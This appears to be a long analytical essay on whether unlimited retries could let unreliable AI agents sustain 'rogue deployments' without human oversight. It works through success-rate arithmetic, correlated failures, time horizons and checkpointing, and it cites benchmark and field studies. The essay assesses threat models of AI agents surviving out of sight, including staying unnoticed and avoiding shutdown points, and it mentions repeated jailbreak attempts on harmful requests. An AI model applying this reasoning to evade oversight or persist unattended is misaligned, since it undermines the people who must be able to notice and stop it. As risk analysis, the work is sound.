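# Whether unlimited retries let unreliable AI agents survive unattended

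## What is the retry argument, and what does surviving unattended require?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In each cycle, a surrounding program gives the model a goal and the record so far, the model picks an action, and the program carries it out (on a command line or in a browser, for example) and adds the result to the record. Usually a person sets the agent's task, pays for the computing and checks the output. An unattended agent has no one to do these things, or to give it a deadline, restart it after a crash or replace a lost password. The model may be small, and it may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware.

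AI agents often fail, but the retry argument is that these failures matter less than one would think, because an agent that fails can try again. If another try takes almost no resources and there is no deadline, even an agent that fails nine times in ten should eventually succeed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators judged that the agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The retry argument challenges judgements like this where they rest on the agents' mistakes.

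An attempt is one try at a task, from the start until the agent stops or starts again. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that an attempt achieves the task. Ruin is an error or event after which the agent cannot continue, however much time it has left, and the per-attempt ruin rate, r, is the probability that an attempt ends in ruin. Ruin is narrower than irreversible error, which covers anything the agent cannot undo. Sending an email to the wrong person is irreversible, for example, but the agent can usually continue afterward. The verifier is whatever decides that an attempt succeeded, which could be a test, an observation of the environment, another model or the agent itself.

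Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of succeeding and r = 0.01 of destroying the agent. If 100 fresh copies of the agent each made one attempt, about ten would succeed, one would be destroyed, and 89 would fail but still be able to try again, which is the case the retry argument addresses.

### The premises

Programmers already work this way. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley coined the name "Ralph", after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*, for a loop that endlessly gives a coding agent the same instructions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* quotes his claim that the technique could replace most outsourcing on new software projects, and his description of it as "deterministically bad in a nondeterministic world". But Huntley was writing about code, and his programmer owns the machine, pays the bills and can stop the loop at any moment.

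The survival version of the argument has no comparable proponent. The closest source is *Personality self-replicators* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous eggsyntax about agents that consist of a few small text files and run on a provider's model. Eggsyntax worries that such agents need very little in order to spread, and that selection would favour the ones that spread best, but the argument doesn't involve retries. The premises below are therefore a reconstruction rather than any particular person's stated position.

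1. Attempts are cheap. A failed attempt costs the agent some computing and little else. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on agents that fund their own operation, enter the overhead of failures and retries as a running cost of its own, next to server rental and tool fees. What agents earn, and what computing costs them, decides whether they can carry it.

2. Time is unlimited. The attempts can go on until one succeeds. How many that takes depends heavily on the length of the task, and whether the agent gets to make them depends on how soon somebody notices a machine that keeps failing.

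3. Attempts differ. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from its hundredth try. Experiments that put one problem to one model many times over bear on this, as do studies of whether copies of a model fail together.

4. The agent can recognise success. Otherwise it will stop too early, or throw away the attempt that worked. The evidence here concerns verifiers and how often they accept a failed attempt.

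5. Failure leaves the agent able to try again. In the notation above, r is zero or close to it. Records of agents that deleted data or lost money test this premise, and so do the rules by which online services lock out a user who fails too often.

These premises seem to imply that an agent with any p above zero eventually succeeds. For a single task they do, provided "attempts differ" is read strongly, to mean that every new attempt has at least some fixed minimum chance of success. If instead the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance and each failure halves the chance of the next, the chances add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20 per cent. Even with unlimited retries, that agent would fail more than four times in five.

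A declining p is a real possibility. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that designed and tested neural networks over a long period. After its first bold experiment failed, the agent turned to cautious variations, and its caution reinforced itself. The researchers judged that it would not have escaped this loop without a prompt from outside. This is only one agent in one project, but the prompt came from a human, and an unattended agent would not have that help.

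The same agent had trouble recognising success. It sometimes treated a turn as finished when it had only submitted a job, or mistook a queued job for a running one. Factor (2026) argues more generally in *The Ralph Wiggum Loop Isn’t a Strategy* that the loop is the easy part, and that anyone who cannot tell a better result from a worse one is wasting time and money. Some loops leave that judgement to the agent. According to *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, the official plugin for running a Ralph loop forbids the agent from falsely declaring success, even if it believes it is stuck or the task is impossible. If the task is impossible and the agent is honest, such a loop has no natural end.

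A designer can make the last premise nearly true by removing the dangerous actions. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work by itself once its user has been away for half an hour. Its policy limits it to inspection, reports, new tools and reversible local maintenance, and rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes to the system. This is a sensible way to leave an agent alone overnight, but it would not work for an agent that has to support itself, because paying for things and dealing with the outside world are a large part of survival.

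### What an unattended agent has to keep doing

The argument so far concerns a single task that the agent needs to complete once, but survival requires more than that. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" by four abilities: the system can make money, turn money into computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another. The last ability is almost the opposite of blind retrying, which repeats the same strategy after each failure.

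An agent that only has to last, without spreading, needs somewhat less:

- It has to keep running. Processes crash and machines restart, and something must bring the agent back in a state from which it can go on.
- It has to pay for computing, whether that means renting a server, buying calls to a model or drawing electricity.
- It has to keep its accounts and keys, since a lost credential cuts it off from whatever lay behind it.
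- It has to stay unnoticed, or else the people who notice it have to tolerate it.

Most of these involve outsiders. eggsyntax says the points where somebody could shut such an agent down include hosting companies, model providers, financial channels and security flaws in the agent's own software. Running an open-weight model on the agent's own machine removes only the model provider from that list.

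None of the four is ever finished, either. Suppose that server rent is due every month, that one missed payment is fatal, and that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of paying on time in any given month. Its chance of surviving a year is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. At 99 per cent a month, it is about 89 per cent. Retries help only before the due date, when the agent can try to raise the money as often as it likes. The agent therefore has a deadline even if nobody assigns it one, so the premise of unlimited time is already weaker for survival than it was for a coding task.

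*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a field trial. The researchers released six agents onto the ordinary internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents had no assigned task, and they counted as dead if they ran out of money. Five ran on commercial models (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT), and the sixth ran on Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model on a local machine. The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them all running with an allowance of $15 a day.

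Some of the problems were basic. Early on, a timer woke the first agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep without attempting anything. Another agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. This caused no catastrophe, but a worse email could have ended the run.

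The six agents were only partly unattended. People opened accounts for them, repaired failures and added software that the agents asked for, partly because sign-up forms, phone verification and tests for human users shut agents out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents built on the same open-source framework, OpenClaw, similarly found that behind most of the seemingly autonomous actions was a person who noticed a failure, restarted a job or nudged the agent. Because the OpenLife researchers also kept changing the system as it ran, their project cannot show how long an unchanged agent would have lasted alone. The help probably made the agents look better at surviving than they were.

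Masumori and colleagues found a more basic problem than money. A model that competently solved problems it was given was markedly worse at identifying the problems it had to solve to keep itself running. The retry argument takes the task as given and concerns how many times the agent must try it. If the agent has not worked out what it needs to do, there is no meaningful chance of success p on each try, and retrying does not help.

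### How evaluations count attempts

Kinniment and colleagues also ran the first relevant tests of these abilities. They built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude model and gave them twelve tasks. These ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a model to handle longer texts. The agents solved only the easiest tasks, and the researchers concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate and adapt on their own.

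That result is dated, since the models are from 2023, and it provides little evidence about retries. The evaluators ran four agents on twelve tasks for a total of 48 runs, or one attempt per agent and task. They set the models to temperature 0, at which a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so a second run would largely have repeated the first. They also ended a run when the agent gave up or got stuck in a repetitive loop, which is when a retry would have begun. They recognized this gap and warned that one has to consider what a capable system might do with "years of runtime" and thousands or millions of copies.

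One of the forty-eight runs shows how an agent could cause its own ruin while working on a survival task. The agent had to make sure that its controlling program would restart if it ever stopped. It wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong location, then tested the script by shutting the program down. Only a dummy was running on that machine. Had it been the real program, the command would have ended the agent, and it could not have retried, however high its p.

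Later test suites measure the abilities needed for survival separately. Eggsyntax notes that RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the copying of a model's weights separately from abilities such as obtaining resources. The post proposes testing whether an agent that has reached a host can keep itself running there for a week, which is closer to the question here.

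Most current evaluations allow retries, but of single calls within an attempt. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, several of the agents may repeat a failed call to the model two or three times. If the whole episode crashes or runs out of time, it scores zero and is not rerun. Repeating calls may not add much to a decent agent. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a rule that allows up to three tries in total for calls that could not connect to the service that executes them, and for operations in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, that hit an input/output error. The researchers found no significant change in task success under any condition, though they caution that this does not prove the rule harmless. Without the rule, the agent recovered in all 102 runs where the fault was temporary.

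Repeating work on the task itself helps more. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), which used older models, measured one agent framework's success as the limit on its rounds of trial and revision rose. Success was zero for the first two rounds, climbed quickly between the third and the tenth, and then levelled off, as one would expect if repetition fixes only the easier failures.

Simulated businesses come closer to measuring survival, because in them an agent can go bankrupt. In one of the environments in *EcoGym* (2026), the agent works as a freelancer, and the run ends if its money or energy falls to zero. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had twelve models run a start-up for a simulated year, three times each. Only three models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with.

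In *RetailBench* (2026), agents managing a shop survived 58 to 180 simulated days, with an average of about 107. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full 180 days, while most of the other open-source models went bankrupt much earlier. These figures come from each model's longest run. Reporting the longest run makes sense if someone can open a new shop after each bankruptcy, but an unattended agent has only one shop and can't open another if that one fails.

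## How much does repetition raise the chance of success?

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with p = 5 per cent has a 48.7 per cent chance of succeeding within 13 attempts and just over a one-half chance within 14. It needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. The mean number of attempts up to the first success, m, satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, because the agent always makes one attempt and with probability 1 − p must start again. This gives m = 1/p, or 20 attempts at 5 per cent. The mean is higher than the median of 14 because a minority of agents fail many times before succeeding. After 20 attempts, 36 per cent of such agents would still not have succeeded.

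| Per-attempt success rate | Attempts for an even chance | Mean number of attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

For small p, the number of attempts in the last column is close to 3/p. If each attempt takes ten minutes, an agent with p = 5 per cent needs about ten hours for its 59 attempts, and an agent with p = 0.1 per cent needs about three weeks for its 2,995. Neither is long for an agent without a deadline. The retry argument looks very strong on these assumptions, but it depends heavily on whether real attempts fit them.

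### Weak models with many attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They measured coverage (also written pass@k), the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Two Llama-3 models attempted school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). The fifth problem set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real bug reports from open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each bug, running as an agent that could browse and edit the code.

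The share of SWE-bench Lite problems that the agent solved in at least one attempt rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best system of the time solved 43 per cent in a single attempt. GPT-4o beat all three weaker models when each had one attempt, but all three passed its single-attempt score when given enough attempts. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug solved 29.6 per cent of the bugs, compared with 24 per cent for one attempt by GPT-4o and 26.7 per cent for one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

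Some very small models gained even more. Over 10,000 attempts, Gemma-2B rose from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent on the programming problems, and Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 57 per cent on MATH. These models are now far behind the best ones, but the experiment remains the clearest demonstration that a weak model given many tries can beat a strong one given a single try. A problem counts towards coverage if any attempt at it is correct, even if nothing can identify which attempt that was.

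The Pythia result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing common answers works better. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compared the models with a single list of the most common answers in MATH's training problems, used for every question. Every Pythia model did worse than the list. The researchers also read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct answers and found wrong reasoning in nine. Llama-3-70B did have real ability. With 1,000 tries, it covered 97 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for the list alone. But ten answers from the model, followed by guesses from the list, covered 91 per cent. Guessing works when a problem has few plausible answers and a wrong one does no harm. No such list exists for working software, or for most of what an agent has to do to keep itself running.

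### Why coverage falls short of the formula

If the DeepSeek agent had the same 15.9 per cent chance of fixing every bug in SWE-bench Lite on each attempt, it would have solved 58 per cent of them within five attempts. It solved 29.6 per cent within five attempts, and still fewer than 58 per cent after 250.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the shortfall. They examined repeated attempts by Pythia models to solve 128 MATH problems and by people or programs to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each task, the chance of failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, with every further attempt cutting it by the same fraction. The average chance of failure across tasks fell much more slowly, as a power law, so the number of attempts had to double to cut it by a given fraction.

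Both can be true because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, differs between tasks. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of tasks. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9 per cent of the tasks unsolved, 100 leave 1 per cent and 1,000 leave 0.1 per cent. If every task had p = 50 per cent, the average success rate on the first attempt would be the same, but ten attempts would leave only 0.1 per cent unsolved. In the mixed set, the agent solves the easy tasks early and spends its remaining attempts on tasks where p is tiny.

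Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse also holds. The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = 1/2, tasks are concentrated near p = 0, and the agent must make four times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law. It eventually complied with every harmful request in the set, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

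The same arithmetic applies to an agent with a single task of unknown difficulty. If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, half of such agents succeed at the first attempt, but the mean number of attempts is infinite because the average of 1/p over that range is infinite. After n straight failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), so an agent that has failed 58 times has a one in 60 chance. This chance falls even though p stays the same, because each failure makes it more likely that p was low from the start.

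### Do attempts fail together?

Two agents that both score 50 per cent on a leaderboard can benefit very differently from retries. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task will solve 99.9 per cent of the tasks if it gets ten attempts at each. An agent that always solves half the tasks and has no chance on the rest will still solve only half, however many attempts it gets. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that an average pass rate does not reveal how success probabilities vary across tasks.

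These agents differ on a second measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. With k = 10, it is 0.1 per cent for the first agent and 50 per cent for the second. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that whenever p varies between tasks, or attempts share some hidden condition, coverage is at most what the formula gives for the average p, and pass^k is at least the average p raised to the power k. Putting an agent's benchmark score into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on what retries can achieve.

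Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed runs of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. The evaluation organisation METR collects these data to estimate how long a task AI models can complete. In 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, well above the 60 per cent or so predicted by a statistical model that assumed the runs were independent.

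This does not prove that one run influences the next, because the prediction of 60 per cent comes from a fit that gives a model the same p on all tasks that take humans equally long. If two one-hour tasks differ in difficulty for the AI, runs of the same task will agree more often than the fit predicts, even if they are independent. Zhao (2026) cites the same figure in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* to ask whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on, and assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Zhao considers the most plausible violation to be correlation between runs launched in the same batch, which may share infrastructure or use nearly deterministic settings.

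An agent with unlimited time can wait and try again later if a faulty server made every run in a batch fail, but waiting doesn't help if the task is too hard for the model. METR's figure doesn't show how much of the agreement between runs comes from each cause, though differences in task difficulty surely account for some of it.

### Repeated runs of recent agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It covers 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, using three open-weight models and two scaffolds (the programs surrounding the model), with ten runs per task in each configuration. Attempts at the same task differed, even at temperature 0. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged over a trivial difference in wording.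 One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched more widely and fixed the bug.

Retries helped, but far less than the formula would suggest. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research problems such as scheduling and delivery routing, has similar figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer open-weight model. The "equal p" column below shows the coverage the formula gives if every task has the average success rate.

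| Agent and tasks | Attempts | One attempt | Coverage with equal p | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (Brown and colleagues) | 5 | 15.9% | 58% | 29.6% |
| DeepSWE, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 88% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 99% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy tasks (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 39.6% | 78% | 56.3% |
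| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, middle tasks (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 28.5% | 63% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard tasks (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 13.7% | 36% | 32.4% |

Successes cluster on certain bugs as much as failures do. DeepSWE solved 15.5 per cent of the bugs on all five attempts, compared with the 0.5 per cent expected if every bug had the same chance of being solved on each attempt. For Devstral-2, the figures were 49.1 per cent and 10 per cent.

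The last row is an exception. On the hard tasks, three attempts raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chance of success by almost as much as the formula allows. It solved 11 of 34 tasks at least once, but only one in all three attempts. Its successes were spread thinly over many tasks, so hard tasks are not always hopeless. But 34 tasks with three runs each are too few to conclude more than that.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen show the same mixture. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark at least once in ten attempts, and about 36 per cent in all ten. It never solved roughly a fifth of the tasks, so repetition made a difference only on the two fifths or so that it solved in some attempts but not all.

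The fifth of tasks that stay out of reach matters more for survival than its size suggests. Coverage is an average over tasks, but an agent that has to run, pay and keep its accounts needs every essential task to work. If it needs to do ten different things and has a 78 per cent chance of being able to do each, the chance that it can do all ten is about 8 per cent. The OSWorld tasks are office work rather than survival tasks, so this figure is only an illustration, but the same multiplication applies to any list of necessities.

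How much agents vary from run to run depends on the test. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks moved between fail, partial credit and pass. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two scaffolds, and found systematic departures from independence. They also cite an earlier result from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, in which GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61 per cent of the time and on all eight attempts 25 per cent of the time. If every attempt at every task had the same, independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent.

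Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. They found low consistency of outcomes in all of them, and only small gains in overall reliability over two years of releases. Inconsistency is bad for a business that wants the same result every day, but it also makes retries useful. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attributed to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Their measure scores failing every time as highly as succeeding every time, so a small model may be consistent because it keeps failing the same tasks. Weak agents, which retries are meant to help, could therefore be the ones whose attempts vary least.

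Newer models still have this problem. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task, with tasks divided into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers. On the "divert" tier, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. On the "stop" tier, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its coverage over three attempts, which means it solved the same tasks every time and retrying solved no additional ones.

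All of these studies give the agent a reset between attempts, which it would not get when running unattended. Khanal and colleagues, for instance, start every run in a fresh copy of the files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k are valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An unattended agent's tenth attempt starts with the half-edited files and open orders left by the first nine, and it may have to deal with people it has already annoyed. Starting this way can help if an earlier attempt did part of the work, but the measured gains from retrying don't show whether it helps more often than it hurts.

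### What a change of approach can and cannot do

So far we have assumed that each attempt repeats the same method. An agent with no deadline can also change its instructions, tools or plan, and unlike repetition, these changes can raise p.

An agent might have five possible methods for a task, of which one works 20 per cent of the time and the others never work. If it picks a method at random and sticks with it, it has a 20 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however long it continues. If it picks again at random before each attempt, its chance of success on each attempt is only 4 per cent, but its chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is 87 per cent and keeps rising after that. Changing methods therefore lets an agent recover from a bad choice, provided that one of the methods works.

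The scaffold can matter more than the number of attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues found that with one scaffold, Devstral-2 at temperature 0 solved 35.4 per cent of the bugs in one attempt and about 60 per cent in five. With a simpler scaffold, it solved 63.8 per cent in one attempt. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, can also help. DeepSWE solved 20.4 per cent at temperature 0 and 31.4 per cent at temperature 1, but Devstral-2 gained nothing from a higher temperature.

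Rewording the instructions is the easiest way to vary a retry. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to paraphrases of the same instructions, so an agent might get past a failure by restating its task, but it might equally fail at a task it would otherwise have completed. Revising the plan has mixed results too. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had agents refine a plan over two rounds, GPT-5's success rate rose from 68.1 to 72.5 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with the same rate it started with.

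Retries helped more when agents were told what had gone wrong. The same researchers allowed agents up to five retries, either with no explanation of the failure or with targeted comments from a simulated user. GPT-5's success rate was 57.6 per cent without retries, 64.5 per cent with unexplained retries and 73 per cent with comments. For the open-weight Kimi 2.5, the figures were 50.8, 62.3 and 72.7 per cent. Clearer initial instructions raised GPT-5's success rate to 68.1 per cent without retries. But those instructions drew on the benchmark's scoring script, and the simulated user had access to the evaluation results. An unattended agent has to get its feedback from error messages and the effects of its actions, and it may misread both.

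None of this helps if every method the agent can use has p = 0. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suggest this is probably because the models' training data included less code. A model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write a correct program, but if p is one in a billion, the average wait at one attempt a minute is 1,900 years. The agent also can't easily tell whether success is impossible or just very unlikely. After ten thousand straight failures, it can infer that p is probably below about 0.03 per cent, but not whether it is one in a million or zero.

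Sometimes an agent fails because it lacks something outside the model, as when phone checks shut out the OpenLife agents. An agent without a phone cannot pass such a check by rephrasing its request, so p stays at zero. A new tool or another person's help could raise p immediately, but getting either is itself a task with its own p.

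## How does the length of a task change the number of attempts needed?

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail, so an agent that nearly always completes a ten-minute task may have a tiny p on a week-long one. METR measures this decline with the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task, which may differ greatly from the time the agent takes.

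Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of the decline. For every minute that a human would need, the agent runs the same small risk of failing. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays over time, and the 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. If the horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

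p = 2^(−t/h)

A task two horizons long is like two one-horizon tasks in a row, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, so p is 25 per cent. At ten horizons, p is 1/1,024, so the agent needs 1,024 attempts on average, and about 3,070 for a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A constant risk makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and failing any step fails the whole task. Ord also took the fit as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. His model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

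The exponent makes the number of attempts very sensitive to the horizon. If the horizon doubles, the number of attempts falls to the square root of its previous value, so 1,024 attempts become 32.

### Current horizons

Zhao estimated horizons of about 11 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 hours for GPT-5.2, using METR's public data but a somewhat different method from METR's own. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best current horizons are probably longer.

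They are also rough. Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 is 121 minutes in METR's older data release and 241 minutes in the newer one, which uses a different set of tasks. Under the half-life model, GPT-5 would need an average of about 970 attempts at a 20-hour task using the first figure and about 32 using the second.

All ten models with an estimated horizon of at least 100 minutes in the newer release are proprietary. Open-weight models matter more for an agent that has to run without a provider, but the available comparison for them uses success rates instead of horizons. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 82 long engineering assignments, each with a series of related requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 per cent of them. Of the open-weight models, GLM-5.1 completed 59.8 per cent, Qwen3.5-27B 56.1 per cent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 37.8 per cent and Kimi K2.5 28 per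 cent. The best open-weight models were close behind GPT-5.4, although GLM-5.1 took more than six times as many recorded steps. The agents could keep revising their work after feedback on which requirement they had failed, so these are not success rates for single attempts.

### Saving progress

The figure of 1,024 attempts applies only if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. The agent needs far fewer if it can save its work after each stretch of one horizon and return to the last save when it fails. Each stretch has an even chance of success and so takes two attempts on average, which makes an average of 20 for all ten stretches. With 28 of these shorter attempts, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of finishing.

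| Task length | Chance of success in one attempt | Mean attempts from the beginning | Mean segment attempts with saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 horizons | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 horizons | 3.1% | 32 | 10 |
| 10 horizons | 0.1% | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 horizons | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 | 40 |

A segment attempt is also much shorter than a full one. The 20 segment attempts contain at most 20 horizons of work, whereas 1,024 full attempts contain up to 10,240. Without saving, the agent would do about 1,480 horizons of work on average even if it noticed every failure immediately and restarted at once. Saving every half horizon instead of every horizon reduces the total to about 14 horizons of work, though each save takes some time.

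To save progress, the agent must recognise that an intermediate state is good and be able to restore it later. If it saves a faulty state, every later attempt starts with that fault. Whether agents can tell good states from faulty ones depends on their verifiers.

When an agent returns to an earlier point, its record of events has to match the state of the world, so copying back some files is not enough. Zhuang and colleagues built a system that saves the agent's files and conversation together. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the system restores both from that point and adds a summary of what the agent has learned since. But apart from the conversation, the system restores only the agent's working directory, so it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. An unattended agent could use the same method for a program it is writing, but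 not for an email it has sent or a payment it has missed.

A model can perform worse when the record it works from doesn't match the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents in the middle of tasks, edited the record and let another model continue. In one experiment, the agent had entered a wrong value. When the researchers changed the record to show the correct value but left the wrong one in place, the next model got 44 per cent of the remaining targets right, compared with 50 per cent with the unedited record. When they added a truthful note about the mistake, it got 66 per cent right, compared with 51 per cent after a neutral note.

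The second experiment involved a change to a database. When the change was missing, the models completed the whole task 28 per cent of the time if the record listed the change as successful, and 45 per cent if it listed the change as failed. When the change was present, the rates were 49 and 38 per cent respectively. The two models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so recent models still rely heavily on the record. An agent creates the same kind of mismatch between its record and the world if it restores yesterday's backup after acting on the outside world today.

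### Does the risk stay constant?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the hazard, the risk of failing in the next minute, to change during a task. The formula gains one parameter, c:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^c)

The hazard is constant if c is 1, falls as the task goes on if c is below 1, and rises if c is above 1. Estimates of c clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the figure for humans was 0.37.

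This makes long tasks look far easier. With c = 0.6, an agent completes a task ten times as long as its horizon 6.3 per cent of the time, so it needs 16 attempts on average instead of 1,024. Short tasks, however, look harder. The longest task that an agent with a ten-hour horizon completes 99 per cent of the time shrinks from about nine minutes to about half a minute. Ord warns that this 99 per cent horizon is deeply uncertain, because the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better and makes the horizon 20 times longer.

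The figure of 16 attempts is valid only if all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could look like a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that each task has its own constant hazard, and that these hazards follow an exponential distribution across tasks. The average success rate at length t is then 1/(1 + t/h), which is 9.1 per cent at ten horizons. If every task had that success rate, 32 attempts would solve 95 per cent of them. In the mixture, however, the median task has a success rate of 1/1,024 per attempt, and about 48 per cent of the tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts each. Even if a horizon curve flattens out at long lengths, retries may therefore have very little chance of solving a typical long task.

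Zhao proves that this ambiguity is general. Many of METR's curves could come from tasks with constant, falling or rising hazards, depending on how difficulty varies between tasks. More data of the same kind would not show which hazard is the right one, because a horizon curve contains only the average success rate at each task length.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, so the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should equal the chance that the two-hour run succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, and the single run must be longer than two hours to match the risk of the two short runs. If the hazard rises, a single run shorter than two hours matches it.

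Zhao applied this test to METR's two data releases and found no evidence that the hazard falls, since no model's 95 per cent interval lay entirely on the falling side. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models all lay entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The evidence for a rising hazard was weaker in the newer release. The interval lay entirely on the rising side for three of the five models with enough runs in different batches, but for none of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that humans had completed while being timed.

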